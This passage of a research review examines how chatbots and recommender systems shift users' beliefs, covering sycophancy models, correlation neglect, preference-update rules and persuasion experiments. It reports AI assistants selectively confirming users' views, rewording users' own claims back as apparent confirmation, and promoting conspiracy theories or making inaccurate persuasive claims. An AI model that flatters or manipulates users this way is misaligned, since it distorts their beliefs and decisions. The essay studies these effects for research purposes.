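Chandra and colleagues simulate an ideal reasoner who considers a question with two possible answers and hears new facts every round. They fitted none of their numbers to people. They treat the simulated user as an upper bound on how robust real people could be, reasoning that if even an ideal reasoner succumbs, people will too. This does not necessarily follow, because she is vulnerable as a result of trusting the bot completely. A person who pays little attention to a chatbot, or also asks a doctor, could do better even with worse reasoning.

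Batista and Griffiths analyse a milder sycophant, which draws its reports from the distribution that would hold if the user's stated view were true. They prove that this bot leaves the average belief unchanged. With the numbers above, suppose a user is 60% sure of the danger. She says so with probability 0.6, and then hears an alarming report with probability 0.6. Otherwise she says "safe" and hears one with probability 0.4. The total chance of an alarming report is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Her belief rises to 69.2% if she hears one and falls to 50% if she doesn't, so the average is 0.52 × 69.2 + 0.48 × 50 ≈ 60%. Each user still drifts toward certainty as the conversation continues, so out of a hundred such users about 60 end up sure of the danger and 40 sure of the opposite, whichever is true. An experimenter who measured only the average belief would see no effect.

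They tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them over three rounds with a chatbot that supplied further examples. The rule was that all the numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". The chatbot's examples were all meant to obey the true rule, which makes it much like the truthful bot that selects.

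When the assistant chose examples to fit the participant's guess, 8.4% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. With random even numbers, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points. An unmodified GPT-5.1 produced results similar to the confirming version, with 5.9% finding the rule and confidence rising by 5.4 points. This is good evidence that selectively presenting true examples can make people more confident than they should be. The evidence is weaker on some details. When examples were chosen to contradict the guess, 14.1% found the rule, which was not significantly better than with confirming examples, and more participants failed to finish in the random condition. The puzzle was also abstract, and participants had nothing at stake.

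Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found something that the naive model does not predict. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, on matters such as investing, sharing money and public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

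In conversations with the ordinary chatbot, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. A participant who weighed them all equally should have moved further that way. Instead, the gap between participants with opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the supporting share rose to 77%, and the gap was about the same as with no chat. Sycophancy thus had an effect in the expected direction, but a stronger influence opposed it.

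Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may have neglected the considerations against their leaning before the chat, so hearing them has more effect. An evidence model can account for this if the user had already thought of some of the points in the chat. Suppose a chat raises six points for the user's leaning and four against, and each new point multiplies the odds by 1.5 in the direction it supports. If all ten are new to her, her odds on her leaning rise by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25. If she had already thought of three of the six, only three new points favour her leaning and four oppose it, so the odds fall by a factor of 1.5. Other explanations are possible, including that people discount flattery. The chats also lasted only about three minutes, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a hundred rounds on one subject.

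### A mind that drifts back

The simulated user also never forgets. If she stopped talking to the bot at 95% confidence, she would stay there for good. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a pull back toward the user's ordinary opinion. They track h, the logarithm of the odds on the delusion, and for a user with no prior leaning the equation reduces to

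dh/dt = a·h − 2r·sinh h

The gain a is the product of how strongly the assistant echoes the user and how much the user likes it, and r is the rate at which the user changes sides unaided. The function sinh h is close to h for small values and grows much faster for large ones. If a is below 2r, the user returns to doubt. If a is above 2r, doubt becomes unstable and the user settles into one of two lasting convictions, which the pull back keeps short of complete certainty. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, the user settles at about 90% confidence.

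Outside evidence enters the equation as a steady push toward the truth. In this example, ignoring chance fluctuations, even a tiny push is enough to lead an undecided user to the true belief. A user who already holds the false conviction gives it up only if the push exceeds about 0.9 in the equation's units, so preventing a false conviction takes much less evidence than correcting one. If the assistant picks true evidence to suit the user, the push changes direction with the user's belief and strengthens it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore suggest that users start several separate conversations while undecided, lean a slightly different way in each, and see whether the assistant's evidence changes sides with them.

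This model is not backed by human data either. It also keeps the bot's sycophancy constant over time, unlike a model by Gallacher. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) reports that the sycophancy in Gallacher's model responds to the user's satisfaction and that this speeds up the spiral. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) stays closer to real conversations by fitting a model of two-way influence to the chat logs of delusional users.

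### Old evidence that sounds new

In Chandra and colleagues' model, the world supplies new facts every round, but a real question may have only a limited number. Suppose there are twenty relevant facts, twelve reassuring and eight alarming. The user starts at even odds, and each fact shifts them by a factor of 1.5. If a truthful sycophant presents the alarming facts first, a user who counts each fact once reaches odds of 1.5⁸, about 26 to 1, or 96% confidence in the falsehood. That is her maximum, and if she goes on to hear the rest, she ends up 84% sure of the truth. A user who counts every repetition as a new fact has no such limit. After the first eight, hearing four of the alarming facts again in different words takes her past 99%.

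Repetition is easy to miss in a conversation because an assistant rewords what it repeats, including what the user told it. If a user mentions that her son had a fever after his injection and later reads in the assistant's summary that fevers have occurred, she may take the summary as confirmation. Assistants seem to do this often, since *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that reflective summaries were the chatbots' most common sycophantic behaviour.

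Researchers call the user's error "correlation neglect". *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as treating one's own information and the AI's as independent, given the true answer, when they overlap. The user then mistakes the AI's agreement for independent confirmation.

Language models make a similar mistake. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models sets of reports, with prompts stating which reports only relayed an earlier observation. Exact Bayesian reasoning counts each observation once, so a relay should not change the estimate. After ordinary training on correct answers to such problems, eight relays still moved the models' estimates by about one unit of log-odds on average, as much as two and a half new reports in the vaccine example. Additional training that penalised such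 shifts reduced them by about 90%, but only in a setting where the origin of every report was available. In an ordinary conversation, the assistant would first have to work out where a claim came from, a problem Huang and colleagues do not address.

Better assistants need not reduce the harm. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show that a more capable AI can make a worker less accurate if the worker double-counts information they both have. Some distrust of the AI may offset this error. But they also find that too little trust is harmful, because a worker who discounts everything the AI reports loses the new information too.

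## The view that the models supply questions to test

The argument from incentives and the Bayesian model both yield predictions about how assistants will affect people. Some researchers use recommender research only to decide what to look for when people talk to assistants, and rely on experiments to find out whether it is there. Li and colleagues, for example, draw on research about social media feeds to identify mechanisms worth investigating in the use of assistants, without assuming that repeated use does harm.

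A model can supply useful questions even if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether chatting with an assistant about horror films makes people like them more. Under biased assimilation, the film model's rule, fans would come to like horror more and detractors less, so the average could stay the same while everybody changes. She should therefore analyse the two groups separately instead of only comparing everyone's average liking before and after. She can also estimate the step size from how fast each participant's affinity changes, and compare it with the figure for a video feed. If the detractors come to like horror more, she knows which part of the model failed.

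Dean and colleagues make the same case for models of this kind in general. They say that when a model fails, either the interaction works differently than expected or the model has missed something important, and both are worth knowing. They also expect some principles to carry over from older systems to new ones, which would let researchers look for problems before they occur. They want simple models for that purpose, because these make it easier to see what causes an effect, and models with observable quantities for measuring an effect in real use.

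### A poor record as forecasts

Recommender models have not predicted recommenders very well, which is a reason for caution. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, starts from two findings that seem to conflict. Automated audits, in which a program blindly follows a site's recommendations, led to increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, but studies of browsing found that real people mostly reached extreme content by other routes, such as links from other websites.

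Horta Ribeiro and colleagues use simulated users who value items differently to resolve the conflict. In their model, extreme content is a niche product. A user who accepts every recommendation ends up there, but a user with a choice seldom picks it, and the recommender may then show it less. The audits correctly described a program that accepts every recommendation, but that program was a poor substitute for a person. Tests of assistants run the same risk, since a simulated user who accepts every reply may escalate where a real one would stop. Li and colleagues accept synthetic users for exploring patterns, but want human evidence for any claim about people.

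Amplification was a conditional result from the start. Summarizing the work by Kalimeris and colleagues, Facebook (2021) says that a recommender can produce the effect "for certain user behaviors". Kalimeris and colleagues also tested a remedy that the theory suggested, and found that showing less potentially objectionable content on a large video recommender could increase engagement by up to 2%. This supports the remedy but doesn't show whether the viewers' tastes had been growing stronger.

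For a long time, there was hardly any data for a direct test. Much of the theory uses bandit algorithms, which try out options and favour those that get better results. According to *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023), papers that added changing preferences to these algorithms had no evidence on whether preferences change over short periods. Existing datasets did not record the sequence of items each user saw and how they reacted to each one. The field test collected ratings from human participants. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledged in their 2022 work on recommenders that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

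### From feeds to conversations

To say what an experimenter should look at in a conversation, Li and colleagues match feeds to assistants at five points in the loop:

| Stage | In a feed | In a conversation | What to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Clicks, follows, time spent, reactions | Requests, corrections, things the user reveals, return visits | Which signals affect later exchanges |
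| Inference | Guesses about interests and likely engagement | Readings of the user's goals, beliefs and circumstances | Which guesses last and which get revised |
| Personalisation | Ranking existing items | Fitting the framing, explanations, questions and advice to the user | Whether options widen or narrow |
| Influence | Exposure, social feedback, visible group norms | Reassurance, recommendations, replies to objections | What changes in judgement, behaviour and reliance |
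| Updating | New ranking signals, new choices by the user | Changes to the context or memory, and the user's next request | Whether a pattern gets corrected, kept up or amplified |

They give four reasons to suspect that the loop of observation, adaptation and renewed influence is tighter in conversation. An assistant writes its own replies, and it can use the meaning of what people say. It may also have persistent memory, where a mistaken assumption about the user can last as easily as a useful preference. Finally, the same assistant may help with work, shopping and a marriage, so something it infers in one area can affect its advice in another.

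Li and colleagues offer these reasons as a hypothesis, not a measured comparison, but each suggests an experiment. One could switch memory on for half the participants, or let an assistant use what it learned about someone's job when it advises them about a friend. Li and colleagues also propose varying the order in which users reveal things, the pauses between sessions and whether the user disagrees.

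Such comparisons mislead easily without random assignment. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different ways of interacting with a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to the outcomes. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have been a symptom rather than a cause.

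The last column of the table leaves every answer open. Options may widen or narrow, and feedback may correct a pattern or amplify it. That is enough to lay out the questions, but an experimenter also needs a prediction that could turn out to be false. To get one, she has to return to the models and choose a rule for how people's preferences change.

### Which rule?

The choice is harder than the film model makes it look. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, complain that researchers often pick an update rule without saying which psychological effect it represents. They take three effects from psychology and write a rule for each. Here p is the preference vector, q the item's vector and γ (gamma) the size of the step:

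mere exposure: new p = p + γ (q − p)

hedonic adaptation: new p = p + γ (b − p)

operant conditioning: new p = p + γ |s| (±q − p)

Under mere exposure, the viewer moves a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever the system shows. Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of pleasure or displeasure to fade, and it pulls the viewer back to a baseline b whatever the item. Operant conditioning makes people repeat what turned out well and avoid what turned out badly. Its rule depends on a surprise s, which compares the viewer's rating with a running average of earlier ratings. A pleasant surprise moves the viewer toward q and an unpleasant one toward −q. (The printed formula for s subtracts the two the wrong way round, which would make disappointing items attractive. The description in the text fits the version here.)

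The models give different results for the viewer who starts with an affinity of −0.5 for horror and is repeatedly shown the horror film, with γ set to 0.1. Under biased assimilation, the affinity falls to −0.83 after ten rounds. Under mere exposure, it rises to −0.35 after one round, turns positive in the fourth and reaches 0.48 after ten. Under hedonic adaptation, it doesn't change if −0.5 is the baseline. Under operant conditioning, if the viewer expected a neutral experience, disappointment lowers the affinity to −0.52, but the viewer then expects little and the affinity hardly changes again, apart from random noise.

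The operant conditioning model predicts stranger behavior for a viewer who likes the film. At first each showing beats expectations, so the viewer's taste for the film grows. Once expectations catch up, a slightly weak showing counts as a disappointment. The running average then falls more slowly than the ratings, so every later showing disappoints too. The taste collapses to nearly nothing, expectations fade, and the cycle starts again with another film. Curmei and colleagues know of no evidence for such swings in the psychology they reviewed, and say the formula may be at fault.

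The cited experiments don't settle which rule to use, since further exposure can make people like something more or less. In one, people found the proportions of a made-up product more attractive each time they saw it, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds in and one minute in. Both effects may well operate at once. If mere exposure and hedonic adaptation are equally strong, our viewer settles halfway between the film and the baseline, at an affinity of 0.25. If mere exposure is ten times stronger, the viewer settles at 0.86. The useful question is then how strong the two effects are relative to each other, which an experiment can estimate.

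Curmei and colleagues criticize some well-known models on these grounds. In a 2019 model by Jiang and colleagues, interest in a repeated item grows without limit, which is implausible for any person. In the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, the system's estimate of the user directly changes the user's true preferences, which may get the causes wrong. Carroll and colleagues based their simulated users on an economic theory in which people choose the preferences they expect to bring them more engagement. An earlier version of that work did not discuss whether the theory suits recommenders. Users who adopt whatever tastes will be well served are already inclined to drift toward easy-to-satisfy preferences, so the assumed psychology probably accounts for part of the drift in the simulation.

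The critics also did not carry out the last step of their own method, a comparison against data from a working recommender. Their three rules and biased assimilation together allow a taste to rise, fall, swing back and forth or stay the same, so almost any experimental result will agree with some rule. A test therefore means little unless the experimenter commits to one rule beforehand.

A test also needs a baseline, since tastes change even without a system's influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest estimating how people would change under a recommender that picks at random. In their simulation, tastes under the random recommender drifted in the opposite direction from tastes under a recommender trained for long-term engagement. Comparing users only with their own starting tastes would have understated the trained recommender's influence.

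### Two posts with the same number

All these rules have another weakness when the item is a sentence. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, argue that purely numerical models of opinion miss what a message says and how it says it. Two posts that support remote work equally strongly get the same number, even if their tones differ.

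One test of this used language models to play social-media users. Their opinions on remote work ran from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The sender was in favour, at 0.6, and the recipients started at −0.2, −0.4 or −0.6. One post said that remote work helps people focus and spares them the commute. The other added a sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed. Each version went to each kind of recipient 20 times. After the polite post, recipients moved toward the sender by 0.23 on average, a little over one step on the scale, and 53% of them moved that way. After the rude post, they moved toward the sender by 0.06 on average, and 27% of them moved that way.

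This may not show much about people. The prompt told the simulated users that a dismissive post can provoke pushback, so they may simply have done what it described. The comparison also used only one pair of posts. The simulated users had their own biases too, and in a wider set of trials GPT-4.1-mini drifted slightly in favour of remote work while a DeepSeek model drifted slightly against it.

A numerical model could handle this pair of posts if each message's vector had an entry for rudeness. But the modeller has to know in advance that rudeness matters, and the next pair may differ in something else, such as whether the argument answers the reader's objection. The result is still a good hypothesis to test, because anyone can have an assistant make the same case to real people in two tones.

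### What each prediction needs

The predictions rest on different assumptions, so a test can refute one without refuting the others. In the table, a fixed-length vector is a list with a set number of entries. Dean and Morgenstern also rescale it to length one. A reactive system's output depends on what the individual user does, and learning from the same user means using that person's feedback to revise an estimate of them. The last row adds the assumption that Curmei and colleagues question.

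| Assumption | Does amplification need it? | Does drift toward easy-to-satisfy preferences need it? | Does loss of reachability need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite catalogue | No, but mode collapse does | Only if some tastes are easier to satisfy because more items suit them | Yes |
| Fixed-length vector | No, but rescaling makes other tastes shrink as one grows | No, any state that affects the user's judgements will do | Yes for the number of entries, no for the rescaling |
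| Reactive system | Only to find an item the user already likes | Not always: showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step is enough | Yes, since the user must be able to change the output |
| Learning from the same user | Not once the system has such an item | No, if data from other users show how people change | Yes, through the user's ratings |
| Optimisation over time | No | Yes for the incentive, though a short-sighted recommender also shifted simulated users, by less | No |
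| A rule by which users change | Yes, and one that strengthens existing tastes | Yes, with some state that pays the system more | No, tastes can stay fixed |

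## Whether exposure or reasons change a user's mind

Amplification and drift toward easy-to-satisfy preferences both depend on how users change, and the candidate rules for that change fall into two families. Under an exposure rule, the change depends on which content the system shows and how often. Biased assimilation (the vector rule of the film model) and mere exposure are both exposure rules. Under an argument rule, the change depends on what the message says, whether the point is new, and what the user already believes. The simplest version is the Bayesian user's formula with the added condition that repeating a point the user has already taken into account changes nothing.

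### One believer, three rules

Suppose someone is 80% sure that the moon landings were faked, and an assistant argues that they were real. The exposure rules use the film model's scale from −1 to 1, where 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.6, so the believer's affinity for the assistant's message is −0.6. Assume that both exposure rules use a step size of 0.1, and that each new argument is 1.5 times as likely if the landings were real as if they were faked. The table shows how sure the believer is afterwards that they were faked.

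| Rule | After one message | After the same message five times | After five different arguments for the same stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased assimilation | 82% | 89% | 89% |
| Mere exposure | 72% | 47% | 47% |
| Argument rule | 73% | 73% | 35% |

The chosen step sizes affect the exact figures but not the pattern. Repeating a point keeps changing the belief under both exposure rules but stops having any effect under the argument rule. Under the exposure rules, a new argument for the same stance has the same effect as repeating the old one, because all five messages have the same vector.

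The rules also disagree about content that the user dislikes. Under biased assimilation, hearing the case against the belief makes the believer surer of it, which is the recoil that the film model predicts for a viewer who dislikes horror. The other two rules predict that the believer comes round. An experiment in which opponents come round would therefore count against biased assimilation without showing whether exposure or reasons did the work. (A Bayesian who distrusts the assistant could recoil too.)

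### Arguing with believers

The best-known test of this kind is a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in *Science*. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why, then had a language model argue against it. The standardised effects in two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15, where 1 is a shift as large as the typical spread between people. These effects are unusually large for a correction, and the change was still there two months later.

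*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the test on 2,193 American adults, first with GPT-4 and then with GPT-5.2. Participants had all rated their belief in their theory at 50 or higher on a scale from 0 to 100, so biased assimilation predicts that nobody should have become less sure. In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after a conversation about the person's own theory. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked with the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Of those who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the comparison group. With a step size of 0.1 and three replies from the assistant, biased assimilation predicts a rise from 80.5 to about 86. Changing the step size would change how large the predicted rise is, but could not produce a fall.

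An average drop in belief can hide people whose belief rose. Belief fell on average even among the fifth of participants who had been surest and among those who called the theory very important to their worldview. But in the first experiment, 474 of the 1,058 people who explained their reaction ended up with the same rating or a higher one. That figure combines people whose rating stayed the same with people whose rating rose, so a minority may have behaved as biased assimilation predicts.

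Other studies found similar results. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found the effect even when participants thought the AI was human. A separate team in the Netherlands and Germany found in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) that chatbots lowered such beliefs despite people seeing them as AI, not because of it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to theories about events still in progress.

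*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, on politics. In conversations with 76,977 British adults, language models argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants' agreement rose by 9.4 points out of 100 on average, and by 15.2 points among those who had initially disagreed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with 6,923 participants. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, who included champion debaters. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations also shifted opinions, even though nobody had instructed the model to persuade. In one condition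 the shift was strong even among people who began on the other side.

The main evidence for recoil comes from a much smaller experiment on defence budgets, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025). Of 35 conservatives who talked with a chatbot arguing for cuts, 12 resisted by keeping or raising their preferred budget. With a neutral chatbot, 9 of 35 did so. This three-person difference could easily be chance, and keeping the same budget is not recoil.

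Recoil is thus a poor prediction for assistants that give arguments, at least for the average person. The other two rules also have trouble predicting how the effect varies with the strength of a person's initial belief. Under the argument rule, each conversation divides everyone's odds by the same factor, so people who are nearly certain should move much less in percentage points than people who are only fairly sure. When the factor is set to match the average result of the second conspiracy experiment, this rule predicts an effect about six points smaller for every additional 15 points of initial belief (roughly one standard deviation). Mere exposure predicts an effect about 2.4 points larger, because the people furthest from the message take the longest steps. Costello and colleagues estimated that it was 0.9 points smaller, with an interval from 3.8 points smaller to 2.0 points larger,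 so neither rule fits well. Strong believers may move more than the argument rule predicts because a rating of 95 doesn't mean a probability of 95%, or because they offer more reasons for the AI to answer.

### The same stance without the evidence

Costello and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when the arguments change but the stance stays the same. In the first of their 2026 experiments, they removed one feature of the conversation at a time. In one version, the AI still told participants that their theory was false, but it was instructed not to use evidence or reasoned counterargument. It used stories, analogies and emotional appeals instead, and made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief in the theory fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9.

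An exposure rule that takes only the stance as input cannot account for that gap. The remaining 3.8 points are about what a stance without evidence produced. Some of that change may be ordinary drift back from a high rating, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's comparison group.

The other versions kept the evidence and lost little:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
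|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Participants hear that it is a debate | 11.9 |
| AI gives replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI uses no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so the removed features may still have had a smaller effect. The version without evidence also dropped several things, including sources and precise detail, so it is unclear which mattered most.

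The political experiments support the same conclusion. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned their models one of eight prompts. A prompt to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts for moral reframing and deep canvassing (an unhurried, non-judgemental conversation about personal experience) moved opinions less than the plain instruction. Across prompts, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3-point change in opinion.

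The 2026 successor tested the link by limiting the AI to replies of human length at human speed. The AI then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and lost its whole advantage over debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues had coached. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

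This supports the argument rule only up to a point. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and counting only accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than counting all claims. This is still consistent with an argument rule, which depends on what the listener takes to be evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could also talk people into conspiracy theories. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at this, so restricting the available reasons weakened its influence there too.

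A more serious difficulty is that people may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one, as Hackenburg and colleagues allow. Persuasion would then depend on the number of claims much as an exposure rule makes preferences depend on the number of times films are shown. In the conspiracy experiment, the shorter replies contained a third fewer claims and worked no worse, which suggests that relevance matters more than quantity, but the comparison could have missed a moderate loss of persuasion.

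### How much a personal match matters

In the film model, how a viewer changes depends on the match between viewer and film. Under a rule where arguments change the user's mind, knowing the user helps only if it leads the assistant to better arguments. The 2025 experiments measured how much this knowledge helps by giving models information about participants, such as their initial attitude and their written reasons for it, or by training models on data that included age, party and ideology. This table compares the gain from personal information with the gains from other changes to the assistant.

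| Change to the assistant | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, averaged over three methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with the plain prompt | 2.29 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, for open models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same scale, with different post-training | 3.50 |

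Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and it includes preference training. The second model added much less, 0.63 points, to commercial models that their developers had already post-trained.

The 0.43 points for personalisation measure the benefit of knowing more about the participant in advance. The model could answer what the participant had just typed in every conversation, with or without a profile, so the small figure doesn't show that responding to the user is unimportant. It does suggest that the recommender's main source of power, its estimate of the user, matters less when the system can make an argument.

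### Hearing it again

None of these experiments deliberately repeated a point, so they don't directly test the first column of differences in the table of rules. The indirect evidence is mixed. In the second conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's belief, which had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. In the 2025 political experiments, a fixed message of 200 words had about 70% of the effect of a conversation. The first message seems to produce most of the effect, as one would expect if people learn the strongest points early. But later replies also answer new objections, so they are not repeats of the first.

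The argument rule also predicts that people who have already heard the case against their theory will move less. Costello and colleagues found no sign of this when they asked participants whether they had heard many counterarguments or had discussed the belief with people who disagreed. This is weak evidence against the rule, because participants may have heard many arguments but not the ones the AI used. Costello and colleagues suggest measuring how familiar people are with the AI's particular arguments.

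How long the effects last also bears on repetition. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, the effects had faded little after two months. Effects on political opinions faded faster. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. In their 2026 study, they contacted 2,782 people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

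Neither biased assimilation nor the argument rule includes the fading of opinions. Opinions would fade if they were pulled back toward a baseline, as in hedonic adaptation, or if people forgot the facts. If opinions fade, how often people talk with an assistant matters even under an argument rule, because a repeated conversation can remind them of what they have forgotten.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) had 770 Italian adults discuss one topic, such as climate change, with the same model in four weekly sessions. After each session, participants rated how far their opinion had changed. Because the transcripts are public, a researcher could check which claims in the third week had already appeared in the first, and whether participants reported smaller changes when claims were repeated. This evidence would be limited because nobody had a comparison conversation on an unrelated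 subject, participants judged their own change after the fact, and only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four sessions.

### Five days of relationship advice

Repeated contact may change how people see the assistant even if it changes none of their other beliefs. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tailored to you*, a randomised trial at Google DeepMind. The 992 people in the analysis talked with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had its own topic, such as personal boundaries.

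One group's assistant kept nothing from one day to the next. A second group's assistant received summaries of their earlier conversations (memory-based personalisation). A third group's assistant received a description of the person based on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand (survey-based personalisation). Both personalised groups rated their assistant as much more personalised than the first group did.

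The table gives the average change from one session to the next, with standardised effects in brackets.

| Outcome | Change per session | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the assistant | +0.15 (0.19) | None detected |
| Perceived competence | +0.14 (0.15) | None detected |
| Perceived usefulness | +0.14 (0.12) | None detected |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation, as rated by users | +0.11 (0.12) | None detected |
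| Personal disclosures, counted in the transcripts | +0.16 (0.13) | Rose faster with memory, by a further 0.10 per session |
| Willingness to take the advice | +0.08 (0.08) | Lower at first in both personalised groups |
| Appropriateness of the replies | No change | None detected |

Closeness, competence and usefulness rose with each day of use, and personalisation did not detectably speed this up. The groups differed most in willingness to take advice. After the first session, it was 0.34 points lower with memory and 0.39 points lower with the survey than with neither. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist an assistant that seems to know them too early. That cannot fully explain the result for the memory group, because on the first day its assistant had instructions to personalise but no earlier conversations to draw on. By the fifth session, the gap for the survey group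 had shrunk to about 0.19 points.

Over the week, participants in all groups came to find it more acceptable to seek advice, care or friendship from chatbots and to share intimate information with them. The no-personalisation and memory groups also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but the survey group showed no such decline. Personalisation had no detectable effect on participants' regret about sharing information, their confidence in their own abilities, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from the AI in a final task.

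These results look like mere exposure, with the assistant in place of the film, but the trial does not establish that. Everyone used an assistant, so the trial cannot separate the effect of contact from the effects of answering the same questions five days in a row or moving to a new topic. The analysis also leaves out people who quit, who may have liked the assistant less, though similar numbers quit in each group. Users may also have learned from the assistant's helpful answers that it was competent. Testing an assistant that gives mediocre advice would help distinguish exposure from learning. Its ratings should still rise over the days if mere exposure is the cause, but fall if users are learning from its answers.

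Akbulut and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's beliefs about the world changed, but people's attitudes to an assistant may affect how much weight they give to what it tells them. Costello and colleagues pooled three conspiracy experiments with 2,594 participants and found that the AI's effect was 2.1 points larger for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. If five days of use raised trust by about 0.56 points, as much as it raised perceived competence, the effect would grow by about 1.2 points. That is small beside the 10.7 points by which the AI moved people with low trust. The 1.2-point estimate is uncertain because the trust and competence scales may not be equivalent and trust may not cause the larger effect.

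### An experiment on repetition

For beliefs about the world, the experiments favour the argument rule over the exposure rule. People who disagree with the assistant's stance move toward it on average, and most of the effect disappears when the assistant gives no evidence. Attitudes to the assistant strengthen with contact, as an exposure rule predicts, but learning from good answers could also explain this. It is still unclear whether repetition changes beliefs too.

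An experimenter could recruit people who hold the same mistaken belief and have each talk with an assistant once a week for five weeks. One group would hear a new argument every week, a second would hear the first week's argument repeated word for word, a third would hear it in different words each time, and a fourth would talk about something unrelated. Mere exposure predicts the same steady fall in belief for the first three groups. The argument rule predicts that belief keeps falling after the first week only in the group that hears new arguments. People who commit correlation neglect, mistaking a reworded argument for a new one, would also keep losing belief if the argument was reworded, but not if it was repeated exactly.

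She should measure belief before and after every session, because a repeat may only restore what a participant has forgotten during the week. If so, each repeat would lower belief only to its level after the first session, whereas mere exposure would lower it further each time. She should also ask participants which arguments they already knew, and measure their attitudes to the assistant separately.

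The study would need more than 800 people in each group if new arguments add only about three points to the effect of a repeated one, which is roughly what the rest of the conversation seemed to add to a single message. With about 350 people in each of two groups, Costello and colleagues could reliably detect a difference as small as 4.6 points between a conversation and a single message.

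## Whether a few numbers can represent a user in conversation

All the rules compared on the moon-landing believer described that person by a single number, how sure they were. The film model similarly describes a person by a short preference vector. Both descriptions leave out nearly everything the person has said and heard, but these omissions matter only if the missing details affect what the person does next.

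### What a state has to keep

Engineers who design automatic controllers have the same problem. A controller's record of its observations and actions keeps growing, so the controller summarizes it in a state, which it updates after each event. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives two properties that together make such a state as good as the full record for choosing actions. To apply them to a conversation, let H be everything the user and the assistant have said so far, z the state a modeller computes from H, and m the assistant's next message.

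expected response, given H and m = expected response, given z and m

chance of each next z, given H and m = chance of each next z, given z and m

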